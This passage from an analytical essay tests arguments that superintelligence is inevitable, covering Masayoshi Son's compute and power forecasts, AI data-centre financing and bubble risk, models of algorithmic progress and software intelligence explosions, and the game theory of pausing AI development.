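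The electricity figures are further apart. In January 2026, the world's 15 million H100 equivalents needed a little over 10 GW, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). That is about 0.7 kilowatts each, a third of what Son allowed per chip. At the same efficiency, 200 million H100 equivalents would need about 130 GW, or less with newer chips. By the end of 2028, on the most generous count, the world could therefore have Son's number of chips while using less than a third of the power he allowed for.

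His 2026 forecast has a more basic problem. The Next Web's *Masayoshi Son says AI will cost $5tn a year by 2040* reports that he put 3 terawatts at 1.8 times the world's current power consumption. Running all year, 3 terawatts would use

3 TW × 8,760 hours = 26,280 TWh.

The world generates roughly 30,000 TWh of electricity a year, so the correct ratio is about 0.9. Son's figure of 1.8 would be right only if the whole world used about 14,600 TWh a year. China's energy administration expects data centres to take 91 GW by 2030, about 6% of the country's electricity, which implies that China alone would use about 13,300 TWh a year.

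Half of Son's multiple is still an enormous amount of electricity, but the growth rate is less outlandish than the total. If the draw of 64 GW quadruples between 2025 and 2030, as SemiAnalysis forecasts, and then quadruples again every five years, it will reach 64 × 4³ = 4,096 GW in 2040. Son's forecast is somewhat below that, but it is hard to believe because the growth would have to last so long. The industry can expand by taking capacity from other users while it uses as much electricity as Germany, but not once it uses nearly as much as the whole world. Son expects gas to supply the power at first and nuclear fusion later, although nobody yet sells electricity from fusion.

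The forecast spending is also too low for the forecast power. Getting from 64 GW to 3,000 GW in 14 years means adding about 210 GW a year. At today's prices, $5 trillion buys 83 to 125 GW, and Son's $5 trillion also has to pay for chip factories and power stations. Costs per gigawatt would have to fall by at least 40%, even without counting the cost of replacing worn-out chips.

Son did not publish how he derived any of these figures. According to The Next Web, he defended the spending by supposing that AI revenue reaches 20% of the world economy, which would make $5 trillion "a rounding error". He has also given no reason to think that 400 GW would produce ASI and 200 GW wouldn't.

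### Who pays

Until this autumn, the biggest builders could pay for their data centres mostly out of what they earned. In June, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* projected that spending at Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle would overtake the cash from their operations in the third quarter, and it did. Richard Waters writes in *هل تملك الأسواق السيولة الكافية لتمويل طفرة الذكاء الاصطناعي؟*, a Financial Times column published in Arabic, that the five spent $33 billion more than their businesses brought in. Of the four largest spenders, only Microsoft still had cash left over.

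Investors disliked the results. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft lost about $900 billion of market value in a day, according to Business Standard's *AI capex boom* (2026). Google's parent company, Alphabet, now plans to raise $85 billion by selling shares, and Meta plans to raise $95 billion.

Smaller companies have more trouble borrowing. CoreWeave, which rents out Nvidia's chips, pays about 7% interest on most of its debt because creditworthy customers have signed contracts to use the chips. *The Perilous State of the AI Trade* (Rike and Buchanan, 2026) reports that buyers of its ordinary bonds now want 15% to 16%. On a billion dollars of borrowing, the difference is at least $80 million a year. Across the industry, new AI debt fell from $113 billion in June to $23 billion in September, according to *AI: The $10 Trillion AI Build Meets Its Bankers* (Parekh, 2026). Parekh still expects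 the data centres to be built, but more slowly.

Large technology companies get round this limit by using their strong credit to help developers borrow. A company signs a long lease on a data centre that hasn't been built, and a developer with weaker credit uses the lease to borrow the money to build it. The company may also sign a take-or-pay contract, which commits it to paying whether or not it uses the capacity, or guarantee that the equipment will be worth a certain amount when the lease ends.

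The Irish Times' *Will the US's gigantic $3.8tn bet on AI backfire?* (2026) reports that the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, examined these promises for the first time in its latest financial stability report. Seven companies, including Broadcom, Nvidia and Oracle, will have about $800 billion of AI-related debt on their books by the end of the year. They have also signed more than $1 trillion of leases that haven't started and made more than $2 trillion of take-or-pay commitments and guarantees. The Fed sees some benefit in this, because rich firms would absorb losses that might otherwise spread through the financial system, but it warns that those firms could lose far more in a downturn than the debts on their books suggest.

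So far, tighter credit has slowed the weaker builders but left the plans of the strong ones largely intact. Several of the largest companies have already announced that they will spend more in 2027, according to Waters. But they may find it harder to raise the money. Sözcü's *Jensen Huang'ın dönüşü yetmedi*, a Turkish article citing CNBC, reports an American fund manager's remark that there isn't enough money for everyone.

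### Is it a bubble?

Son told his Tokyo audience that this is "a foolish question", because AI will transform people's lives and be profitable, as BNN Bloomberg's *SoftBank Group’s CEO says US$5 trillion a year needed globally* (2026) reports. His answer confuses the value of a technology with the price investors pay for it. Railways and the internet changed the world but ruined many of their investors. Philippe Aghion, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on innovation and growth, told Satariano and colleagues that a bubble has burst in every technological revolution so far.

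Demand for what the data centres produce is real. In the third quarter, revenue rose 103% to $30.7 billion at Google's cloud business and 39% to $46 billion at Amazon's. Google says it can't meet all its demand. Only about 1% of data-centre space in North America is empty, according to the JLL figures that Semler cites. In the late 1990s, by contrast, telecoms companies buried huge lengths of cable that nobody used.

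But spending has grown faster than even this revenue. Google and Amazon took in about $77 billion from their cloud businesses that quarter and spent about $127 billion on capital projects, though Amazon's part of that spending includes some unrelated to AI. The companies also have to pay for electricity and staff out of their cloud revenue, which leaves less of it for chips.

The industry's high profit margins are weaker evidence than they appear. Nvidia keeps 75% of its revenue after the direct cost of its products, SpaceX's AI division 65% and Anthropic 85%. But these companies are partly one another's customers, since SpaceX buys chips from Nvidia and Anthropic rents computing power from SpaceX. Their margins all depend on whether the people and businesses that use AI keep paying for it. Waters lists such circular arrangements among the pessimists' main worries, along with rising interest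 rates and commitments that are hard to value.

AI equipment also wears out much faster than a railway. Semler estimates that servers last three to six years, cooling and electrical systems seven to 15, and the buildings 30 to 60. A company that buys chips now has to earn back their cost by about 2032 at the latest. If the builders go bankrupt, their successors will inherit useful buildings and power connections, but computers that are quickly going out of date.

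Wang and Chen argue it is a mistake to ask whether AI as a whole is a bubble. They find solid earnings at the leading chip and cloud companies and "localized bubble dynamics" elsewhere, especially among speculative data-centre projects, AI applications with thin profits, and highly valued private companies that make models. They wrote in May, before the largest firms' cash flow turned negative, so the leading companies may now be financially weaker than they found. Their distinction still fits the evidence better than a yes or no, because lenders have since become most nervous about roughly the same groups in which Wang and Chen saw bubbles.

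### What a financing collapse would do to the dates

Bengio and colleagues call uncertainty over investment a major reason AI's abilities in the coming years are hard to predict. They write that companies may cut spending sharply if it doesn't bring in enough revenue. The fivefold annual growth in training compute would then slow substantially, and progress would depend more on better algorithms.

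A simple calculation gives an idea of the size of the effect. A stock of 20 million H100 equivalents that grows 2.5 times a year implies current sales of about

20 million × ln 2.5 ≈ 18 million a year.

The projections would fail if sales merely stopped growing, even without a crash. If sales stayed at 18 million chips a year and each chip lasted six years, the world's stock would level off at about 108 million and never reach the 200 million expected by the end of 2028. Flat sales are a harsher assumption than flat spending, because each new generation of chips does more calculation per dollar.

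The timing of a collapse would matter. Much of the capacity due in 2027 is already more than half built, and companies have signed nearly a trillion dollars of leases this year that they can't cancel. So a crash next spring would have little effect on a forecast like Amodei's, which runs to mid-2028, unless it bankrupted the laboratories. It would affect forecasts for the 2030s, such as Son's, far more, because they depend on the industry continuing to build at a record pace for most of a decade.

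A fall in investment would hurt some laboratories more than others. OpenAI is making large losses and might have to shrink if investors stopped funding it. Google earns enough from its older businesses to keep training large models, and after a crash it could buy its rivals' chips and half-finished data centres cheaply.

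## Is computing capacity really the binding constraint?

A shortage of chips, power or money slows AI only to the extent that progress depends on having more of them. Nearly everyone agrees that more compute would help. Premise 3 is the stronger claim that a shortage of compute is what now limits progress, so that new data centres alone would make AI advance faster.

AI companies' budgets are some evidence against the claim that computing capacity is the binding constraint. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, cite an estimate that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of training leading models. A company that had all the ideas it needed and lacked only chips would presumably hire fewer researchers and buy more chips.

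### More chips or better methods?

Effective compute grows with both the number of chips and the efficiency of the methods, so a slowdown in one matters less if the other is growing quickly. Suppose the compute in the largest training runs grows fivefold a year, roughly its recent rate, and algorithmic efficiency triples. Effective compute then grows 15-fold a year, and a thousandfold gain takes

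ln 1,000 ÷ ln 15 ≈ 2.55 years.

If physical compute only doubles each year, effective compute grows sixfold a year and the same gain takes about 3.9 years. A severe slowdown in construction would therefore delay that gain by about 16 months. The table repeats the calculation for other estimated rates of efficiency growth.

| Efficiency gain per year | Compute grows 5× a year | Compute grows 2× a year | Compute doesn't grow |
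|---|---|---|---|
| 3× | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 6.3 years |
| 6× | 2.0 years | 2.8 years | 3.9 years |
| 16× | 1.6 years | 2.0 years | 2.5 years |
| 60× | 1.2 years | 1.4 years | 1.7 years |

If efficiency grows 16-fold a year, companies could get the thousandfold gain from the chips they already have, about as quickly as they would if today's building boom continued and efficiency grew threefold a year. If efficiency grows 60-fold a year, stopping all growth in compute would delay the gain by only six months. How much the data centres matter therefore depends heavily on how fast efficiency grows, which is very uncertain.

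### Why estimates of efficiency differ so much

The most widely cited estimate is that training a model of a given ability takes about a third as much compute each year as the year before. Anson Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI (2024) got this figure by fitting a scaling law to models from 2012 to 2023. They let each parameter and each token of training text count for more every year, and estimated how much more.

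A cruder check gives a similar answer. Cunningham and colleagues note that the training needed to match the prediction error of GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, had fallen by a factor of 700 by 2026, or about 2.5 times a year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* also lists Dario Amodei's 2025 guess of about four times a year, and an estimate of about three times a year based on the falling price of using open models.

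Higher estimates usually include more of the training process than the 2024 figure, which covers only the initial training on text. Genewein and colleagues cite a rate of about six times a year, derived from many benchmarks combined, and Cunningham and colleagues cite ten times a year for the whole process.

MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives the highest estimate of algorithmic progress. For each of several levels of ability, its author found the models from 2023 to 2025 that had reached that level with the least compute so far, and measured how quickly this minimum fell. The median was a 16-fold fall per year, while an average that gave more weight to the levels the author trusted most was about 60-fold. The author expected a fall of about 20-fold over the following year, with an 80% interval from 2-fold to 200-fold.

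These figures are for catch-up progress, which is how quickly developers learn to match an existing model with less computing power. Advancing the frontier is harder, because a developer trying to match last year's best model can train a smaller one on its answers, but nobody can do this with a model that doesn't exist yet. The rate at the frontier matters more for a forecast of ASI, so the 16 and the 60 are probably too high to use in one.

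Readers of the post also objected that developers increasingly train models with the benchmarks in mind, and that test questions leak into training data. Newer models also reason at length before answering, which uses compute that figures for training compute don't include.

Companies with the best methods may also have the most chips, which would make it hard to separate the effects of the two. *Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* shows that this pattern makes the estimated efficiency gain too low, while the opposite pattern, in which the best methods appear in small models, makes it too high. According to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, relaxing some of the usual assumptions could change some estimates by almost a factor of ten.

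Epoch AI also suggests that most of the gain may come from better data rather than better algorithms. If so, good data is another scarce input, and a company doesn't get it just by opening a new data centre.

### Research uses compute too

Efficiency gains depend partly on compute because researchers need chips to test new methods, although the table treats the two as independent. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used only 10% of its 2024 research and development compute for the final training of models it released, and the rest for experiments and other training runs. Gan reports that at least 73% of one leading laboratory's compute spending went on things other than serving paying customers, according to its 2026 accounts. If compute grows more slowly, researchers can run fewer new experiments, and efficiency will probably grow more slowly too.

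In the extreme case where efficiency growth is exactly proportional to compute growth, slowing compute growth in the worked example from fivefold to twofold a year also cuts the yearly efficiency gain from threefold to about 1.6-fold. The thousandfold gain then takes nearly six years instead of 3.9.

Some improvements also work only in large models. Hans Gundlach and colleagues, whom Cunningham and colleagues cite, found that methods for the initial training improved by about 2.5 times a year at the largest scale but by only 1.5 at small scale. An extreme version of this pattern is

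C = min(A, T) × T,

where C is the AI's capability, A is the quality of its algorithms and T is training compute. If A and T are both 10, capability is 100. If researchers then make the algorithms a hundred times better without adding compute, capability is still 100, because the smaller of the two numbers is still 10. On this view, much of what analysts count as efficiency would disappear if data centres stopped growing.

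Cunningham and colleagues give a good reply to their own example, which is that researchers may have developed methods for large models because they expected more chips every year. With a fixed supply, researchers would look for methods that make better use of small training runs, as university laboratories already do. The past record can't show how well they would succeed, because compute has never stopped growing.

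### A forecast under slower compute growth

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) makes the clearest case that compute is the limit. It assumes that the pace of algorithmic progress depends on how much compute goes into experiments and how hard new ideas have become to find, and that adding researchers, whether human or AI, doesn't speed it up. It also assumes that AI's time horizon depends on effective training compute.

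Compute and the time horizon both grew at roughly constant rates from 2019 to 2025. Together with the assumptions, this implies that

future horizon growth = past horizon growth × (future compute growth ÷ past compute growth).

Growth here means the exponential rate, so if that rate halves for compute, the horizon takes twice as long to double.

Whitfill and colleagues tested part of this with two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. The models in each family differ in size but share the same methods. On a logarithmic scale, the time horizon rose in nearly a straight line with training compute, over about four orders of magnitude. Ten times the compute made the horizon about 2.8 times as long. Whitfill and colleagues call the evidence consistent with their theory but not decisive, because the line flattened slightly at the top and they tested only two families.

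They then applied the equation to OpenAI's spending projections, in which compute growth slows from about 2028. Under these projections, AI would complete month-long tasks with 50% success in 2033, instead of 2029 on the simple trend. For 80% success, the delay would be seven years. Harder milestones would be delayed more because more of the progress towards them comes after the slowdown begins.

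Different assumptions can lengthen the delay. Allowing for the flattening at the top of the line raised the delay for one-week tasks from two years to seven. Adding human researchers to the model made little difference, since halving compute growth then cut horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%.

The forecast's starting point already looks out of date. By late 2026, GPT-6 Astra could reportedly finish tasks about a working week long, and that length was doubling every 3.6 months. At that rate, one-month tasks are seven or eight months away, well before even the 2029 date that assumed no slowdown. METR's newer tasks may not be comparable with the old ones. But METR also found that faster growth in training compute didn't cause Anthropic's acceleration, which suggests that task length can grow faster, at least for a year or two, without a matching rise in compute.

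Whitfill and colleagues also assume, as they acknowledge, that the main objection to premise 3 is wrong. The objection is that a compute slowdown matters much less if AI systems can improve AI through research that doesn't require many more experiments.

### Could AI speed up research on existing chips?

A software intelligence explosion is a hypothetical form of recursive self-improvement in which AI systems improve AI software faster and faster on a fixed stock of chips, without new data centres. Whether it can happen depends partly on how well thinking can replace experiments.

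Economists often describe such trade-offs with a constant-elasticity production function:

Y = [αK^ρ + (1 − α)L^ρ]^(1/ρ).

Here Y is the pace of progress, K is compute and L is research labour, including the work of AI researchers. The weight α sets how much compute counts, and ρ sets how easily one input replaces the other. The elasticity of substitution, 1 ÷ (1 − ρ), is a more familiar measure of the same thing. Labour can make up for missing compute if this elasticity is above 1, but only up to a ceiling if it is below 1.

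Take an elasticity of 0.5, which means ρ = −1, give both inputs equal weight, and start both at 1. With compute fixed at 1, the formula becomes

Y = 1 ÷ (0.5 + 0.5/L) = 2 ÷ (1 + 1/L).

With L = 1, the pace is 1. Ten times the labour raises it to 1.82 and a thousand times the labour to 1.998, but no amount of labour raises it to 2. The same formula describes a project that spends half its time on thinking and half on running experiments. Even if the thinking took no time, the project would still need half its original time for the experiments.

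The ceiling rises steeply as the elasticity approaches 1:

| Elasticity | ρ | Fastest possible pace with compute fixed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | −1 | 2 times today's |
| 0.71 | −0.4 | About 6 times |
| 0.83 | −0.2 | 32 times |
| 0.87 | −0.15 | About 100 times |
| 0.91 | −0.1 | 1,024 times |
| 1 | 0 | No ceiling |

Researchers at Epoch AI used an estimate of 0.7 for the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital in American manufacturing to argue that a software explosion would soon stall. Tom Davidson, who thinks such an explosion is plausible, replies in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025).

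Davidson points out that economists measure these elasticities in settings where the ratio of labour to capital changes by a factor of about two. An intelligence explosion would change it by many orders of magnitude, and nobody has tested the formula over such a range. The estimates also describe the effect of hiring more factory workers, not of making workers much cleverer or faster at thinking. Over longer periods, economists find elasticities closer to 1, perhaps because people reorganise production around whatever is plentiful. Davidson thinks fast AI researchers could reorganise in days or weeks.

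Davidson also argues that research needs experiments, and needs compute only to run them. When algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of a given ability. A sceptic can object that only experiments close to the size of the largest models count. Davidson replies that algorithmic progress didn't slow down over the past decade, even though the number of those experiments fell because the largest training runs grew faster than the world's supply of chips.

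Davidson's other main argument is that the ceilings are too low to believe. He asks how much faster algorithms would improve if trillions of superintelligent researchers worked on them today. They could design better experiments, stop bad ones early, learn more from small ones and improve every part of the software. He finds a limit of ten times today's pace implausible, and even 30 times doubtful. This argument appeals to intuition, though Davidson checked it by talking to AI researchers. He admits that a sceptic could accept the low ceiling.

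The ceiling also depends on where the calculation starts. Giving both inputs equal weight assumes that 1% more labour would currently help as much as 1% more compute. If compute had a weight of only a quarter, the ceiling at an elasticity of 0.5 would be four instead of two. A commenter on the Alignment Forum's copy of *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* illustrates this by imagining a world with today's chips but only one slow researcher. People there could use the same formula to argue that even billions of superintelligences would speed up that researcher's work only a little, which is absurd.

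Davidson concludes that the elasticity is probably between 0.83 and 1, so compute would barely slow an explosion at first but might well stop it later. He gives a 10–40% chance that effective training compute could grow 100,000-fold in less than a year without new hardware. If it normally grows tenfold a year, that would be five years of progress in one. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden estimate that an explosion has about a 60% chance of fitting more than three years of progress into one, and a 20% chance of fitting in more than ten.

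### Attempts to measure the elasticity

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) estimated the elasticity of substitution between compute and researchers from the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay over that period. If companies respond by buying far more compute per researcher, one can presumably replace the other.

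The simple version of their analysis gives an elasticity of substitution between labour and compute of 2.58, which means that labour replaces compute easily and compute puts no ceiling on progress. Their other version counts how many experiments can be run near the size of the largest models. Those experiments became more expensive because the models grew so quickly. This version gives an elasticity of about zero, so adding researchers without more experiments would achieve nothing.

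The two results support opposite conclusions about premise 3, and the data don't show which is right. The data consist of 27 observations, one for each company and year. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed that every company always spent a third as much on it as on training. That ratio came from a press report about OpenAI in 2024. The estimate that 90% of OpenAI's compute went on experiments and unreleased models implies that it spent closer to nine times as much on research as on training that year, though the two sources may define research differently. A constant error in the ratio wouldn't affect the results, but a ratio that changed over the decade could make them wrong.

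Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, asks instead whether AI labour can replace human labour. In older models, enough weak researchers can always do the work of a strong one. Tadepalli objects that no number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models.

An explosion in Tadepalli's model therefore requires two kinds of progress. AI has to become able to do a growing share of research tasks, or the tasks left to people will hold everything up. It also has to do more research per unit of compute, or the fixed stock of chips will be spread too thinly over the tasks AI has taken on. For each kind, Tadepalli estimates how many times it doubles when cumulative research doubles, and both figures must be above 1:

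- Share of tasks: 3.45, with a 95% interval from 0.60 to 8.22.
- Research per unit of compute: 1.07, with an interval from 0.45 to 2.52.

An explosion occurred in 49% of the simulations. It never happened in the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency growth, but it happened in 85% of those in the fifth with the fastest. The disagreement over whether efficiency grows threefold or 16-fold a year is therefore also the largest source of uncertainty about an explosion.

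The 49% is too high as an overall probability. Tadepalli counts only the compute that runs AI researchers and leaves out any shortage of compute for experiments or training, which Whitfill and Wu were trying to measure. Including those shortages could only lower the figure.

### Is AI research already accelerating itself?

Laboratories' own measures show that AI does much more of the research than it did a year ago. Cunningham and colleagues collect several of them:

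- At Anthropic, the amount of code merged per engineer per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026.
- Anthropic compared its models with human researchers at making decisions in AI research. Claude Mythos Preview did better 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for models released in 2025.
- Anthropic's staff estimated that Claude made them about four times as productive. Technical workers in a METR survey put their own gain at 1.4 to 2 times.
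- OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months.

These figures mostly measure activity, or what people believe about their own productivity. An engineer who merges eight times as much code doesn't necessarily make eight times as many discoveries. OpenAI's share may have grown 100-fold because it started close to zero.

Evidence about results is less impressive. METR had AI agents try to speed up the training of a small language model, a task people had already been competing on. The agents found improvements cheaply at first, but their progress nearly stopped after a few thousand dollars per run. People kept finding improvements, at an estimated cost of about $2,500 for each 1% of extra speed. Ramez Naam found that progress on real work at OpenAI has lagged behind the benchmark trend, which also suggests that more automation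 hasn't yet produced a comparable gain in what AI can do.

Cunningham and colleagues try to work out how close AI is to a self-sustaining acceleration, in which progress speeds up without any growth in human researchers or compute. They multiply three numbers:

1. The return on research, or how much faster efficiency grows than research effort. They estimate that both triple each year, which makes this 1.
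2. The gain in research effort from one more point on the Epoch Capabilities Index. This is the unknown.
3. The gain in capability from better algorithms. They estimate 6.5, which means that ten times the effective compute adds about 15 points to the index.

The product must be greater than 1, so each extra point has to raise research effort by more than 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 15%. The best models gained 16 points between February 2025 and the release of Claude Opus 4.8. If AI made researchers four times as productive over that time, the gain was

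4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09,

or 9% a point. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, so the true gain is probably lower still. They conclude that AI progress isn't yet self-sustaining but that the feedback is getting stronger.

That conclusion depends heavily on the assumption that efficiency triples each year. If efficiency grows sixfold while research effort still triples, the required gain falls from 15% to just over 9%, almost exactly the level they calculate. With tenfold efficiency growth, a rate they also cite, it falls to about 7%, and the acceleration would already be self-sustaining if the fourfold figure were right. But research effort may now be growing much faster than threefold, since companies run so many AI agents, and this would raise the required gain again.

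In this model, even full automation of AI research may not lead to the intelligence explosion that Good expected, because each new idea can be harder to find than the last. Progress can also come in spurts. Suppose half the cost of training comes from a part of the process that AI can improve and half from a part it can't. Even if AI made its part free, training would still cost half as much as before, and the spurt would end because AI couldn't reduce the cost any further.

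A self-sustaining acceleration could also be narrow. AI might keep getting better at making algorithms efficient, where a computer can check the result, without getting much better at medicine, management or anything else that requires data from the world. Cunningham and colleagues consider this more likely in the near term than a broad acceleration. It would produce remarkable software, but it would not amount to ASI, which has to be far better than people at nearly everything.

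### When software runs ahead of the data centres

A software explosion might still need new data centres to run what it produces. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) separates the role of compute in improving AI from its role in running the resulting systems. Its model has a reproduction number, like the one epidemiologists use for a disease. Gains grow from one generation to the next if this number is above 1 and shrink if it is below 1. When it is above 1, each improvement in AI leads to more than enough further improvement to make up for ideas getting harder to find.

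In the basic version, adding compute makes research faster but leaves this number unchanged. A company could build enormous data centres and make rapid progress without starting a self-amplifying process. It could also start one without a visible jump in speed, because the extra gains are small at first.

Burtsev then adds a physical limit. Physical headroom is the compute available when software first reaches AGI, divided by the compute that AGI needs to run. He assumes that ASI needs 100 times as much compute as AGI and that the compute supply grows by about 28% a year. In the scenario he uses, software takes 12 years to get from AGI to ASI.

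| Headroom at AGI | What happens | Approximate delay to ASI |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | Infrastructure stays ahead of software | None |
| 2 | Compute runs short between AGI and ASI | 4 years |
| 0.75 | Compute is already short before AGI | 8 years |

The delays follow from Burtsev's assumptions. With headroom of 2, for example, the supply has to grow 50-fold, which takes ln 50 ÷ 0.25 ≈ 16 years instead of 12. He offers all of the inputs as illustrations, not forecasts.

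The assumed growth in supply is very slow by current standards. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the world's AI computing capacity grows about 3.3-fold a year. At that rate, a 50-fold increase would take just over three years, and compute would no longer cause any delay in this scenario. But the faster the software improves, the more the physical limit matters. In Burtsev's most rapid scenario, software gets from AGI to ASI in less than six months, and nobody can expand the world's data centres 50-fold in that time. Data centres could then be the last thing missing, as believers in inevitability say, but only after AI had produced the necessary ideas.

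### A dilemma for premise 3

The claim that only data centres are missing has a problem whether or not better software is enough to take AI from its present level to ASI. If it is enough, new data centres may bring the date forward, but the outcome depends on whether AI research can sustain its own acceleration, which a company might achieve with the chips it already has. If it isn't enough because research needs more experiments, then compute does limit progress, but experiments only test ideas. A laboratory with ten times the chips and no better ideas can test ten times as many variations of its present methods, and those variations may not include whatever AI still lacks.

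The best reply for a defender of premise 3 is that experiments reliably produce ideas. Whitfill and colleagues assume something like this, because more experimental compute always means faster algorithmic progress in their model. The history of deep learning gives the assumption some support, since researchers have found many improvements by trying things and keeping what worked. The assumption is less convincing for problems that years of experiments haven't solved, such as making models learn from as little experience as people do.

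Even on that assumption, finishing the data centres wouldn't sustain the present pace of progress. In the model, algorithms improve at a steady percentage rate only while compute for experiments keeps growing exponentially. Once construction stops, ideas keep getting harder to find but the number of experiments stays the same, so each year's percentage gain is smaller than the last. ASI might still come eventually, but its date would depend on how long companies could keep multiplying their data centres.

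## Could people decide not to build it?

Companies can keep multiplying their data centres only if they want to and governments let them. Premise 5 is that nobody will prevent the use of those data centres to build ASI. Masayoshi Son asserts this without an argument when he says "it can't be stopped", but Dario Amodei gives one. In November, he wrote that stopping or pausing AI development is infeasible and undesirable, because democracies must not let authoritarian states build AI first, the benefits are great, and companies can build it safely. The first of these reasons suggests that people can't stop, while the other two are reasons for not wanting to. Amodei adds that Anthropic would stop if it concluded that safe AI was impossible.

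### Why nobody may stop

The leading companies are too close together for any of them to slow down without losing significant ground. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's estimate that only a few months usually separate the American companies from one another, and that their lead over Chinese models seldom exceeds six to 12 months. A company with a three-month lead would lose half of it in a six-week delay. If every American company paused for a year, Chinese companies could catch up, unless they paused too or couldn't get enough chips.

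The companies also need revenue. Anthropic alone has committed to about $901 billion of purchases and leases. It could in principle pay for these by selling AI that falls well short of ASI. But customers tend to prefer the best model available, so a company that stops improving its models can expect to lose revenue to competitors that keep improving theirs.

Falling costs will also bring more people into the race. If the compute needed to train a model of a given ability falls to a third of the previous year's level each year, a run that costs $1 billion today will cost about $4 million in five years ($1 billion ÷ 3⁵), even if chips get no cheaper. Far more organisations can afford $4 million, including some that would ignore any agreement among today's leaders.

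Any agreement not to build ASI would also have to hold every year, because ASI only has to be built once. If an agreement had a 97% chance of surviving each year, its chance of surviving for 30 years would be 0.97³⁰, or about 40%. This may be too pessimistic, since agreements can get stronger as people become used to them, but even quite reliable restraint might only postpone ASI.

### The race as a collective-action problem

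These pressures create a collective-action problem, in which each participant does what is best for itself but everyone ends up worse off than if they had cooperated. The table gives made-up payoffs for one company with one rival.

| | The rival holds back | The rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **The company holds back** | 3 | 0 |
| **The company races** | 4 | 1 |

Whatever the rival does, the company gains a point by racing. The rival reasons the same way, so both race and get 1 point each, when each could have had 3 if both had held back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

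The 4 assumes that winning the race alone is a prize. A company that fears losing control of a hastily built superintelligence might value it at only 2. It would then prefer to hold back if its rival does, and would race only if its rival races, which game theorists call an assurance game. If the rival holds back with probability p, holding back is worth 3p to the company and racing is worth 2p + (1 − p). The company should therefore hold back when

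3p > 1 + p, or p > 1/2.

If the company has several rivals, cooperation requires all of them to hold back. If each of five rivals independently has a 90% chance of holding back, the chance that all five do is 0.9⁵, or 59%, and the company should hold back too. With 20 rivals, the chance is 12%, and the company should race. Falling costs let more rivals enter, which makes cooperation harder even among companies that want it.

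Company leaders talk as though they were in an assurance game. In its statement of 30 November, OpenAI complained that it was making important safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories had comparable standards. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical newsletter post, recalls that Anthropic pledged in June to slow down only if every rival did the same. But a company in a prisoner's dilemma could say these things too, since it would lose nothing by saying them.

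The two problems have different solutions. In a prisoner's dilemma, a company races even if it is certain that its rival won't, so somebody has to change the payoffs. With the numbers in the table, a fine of more than one point would be enough. Companies can't fine one another. In September, Amodei warned that some forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and will need government support, presumably because competition law restricts agreements between rivals.

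In an assurance game, trustworthy inspection may be enough, because it lets each company see that the others are holding back. Amodei proposed that every leading company give outside evaluators the same sort of access its employees have. He compared these evaluators to the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks.

American law can't fine laboratories in China. Amodei would instead keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment out of China to stop it from overtaking America during an American slowdown, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi thinks America's lead is large enough to make this worry manageable. The worry seems to apply only to a pause that China doesn't join, so thezvi wants Amodei to say whether he would favour an indefinite pause that included everyone. If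 he wouldn't, rivalry isn't his real objection, and it matters much less whether a pause is feasible.

### Do predictions of inevitability make themselves true?

James O'Sullivan attacks premise 5 differently in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, a December 2025 essay in the magazine Noema. O'Sullivan, who lectures in digital humanities at University College Cork, thinks company leaders are producing the inevitability they claim to have discovered. He calls this "the manufacture of inevitability".

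In O'Sullivan's account, company leaders announce that AGI is near, so investors fund it and researchers work on it. Governments put off regulation because they don't want to handicap their own country's companies. Other kinds of AI research lose money and people, so the future "narrows to match the prediction". O'Sullivan writes that executives who say nobody can stop progress mean "you can't stop us".

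O'Sullivan thinks the vocabulary helps them. People who call "alignment" (getting AI to do what humans want) the central problem have already assumed that somebody will build superhuman AI, and that the difficulty is technical rather than political. Competition also gives companies an excuse to hurry, he argues, because each can point to a less careful rival and present speed as safe and caution as reckless.

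O'Sullivan's account of the money is convincing, since OpenAI depends on investors to cover its losses. But belief can't make an impossible technology work, and many customers pay for AI because it is useful to them now, whatever they think about AGI. He also says that forecasts keep putting human-level AI five to 20 years away. That fairly describes some earlier forecasts, but in AI Impacts' surveys the expected wait has fallen sharply since 2016.

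He also treats the companies' warnings of catastrophe as part of the sales pitch. They may be, but people can also respond to a prediction by trying to prevent it. The Future of Life Institute's petition would be pointless if its signatories thought superintelligence was a fantasy, and Meta's Alexandr Wang used his announcement that superintelligence was arriving to argue that the industry should change course.

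The assurance game suggests a more modest version of O'Sullivan's argument that is hard to dismiss. Suppose every company would hold back if it expected the others to. If influential people keep saying that nobody will stop, each company lowers its estimate of p and races once that estimate falls below one half. The prediction would then come true even though none of the companies wanted it to.

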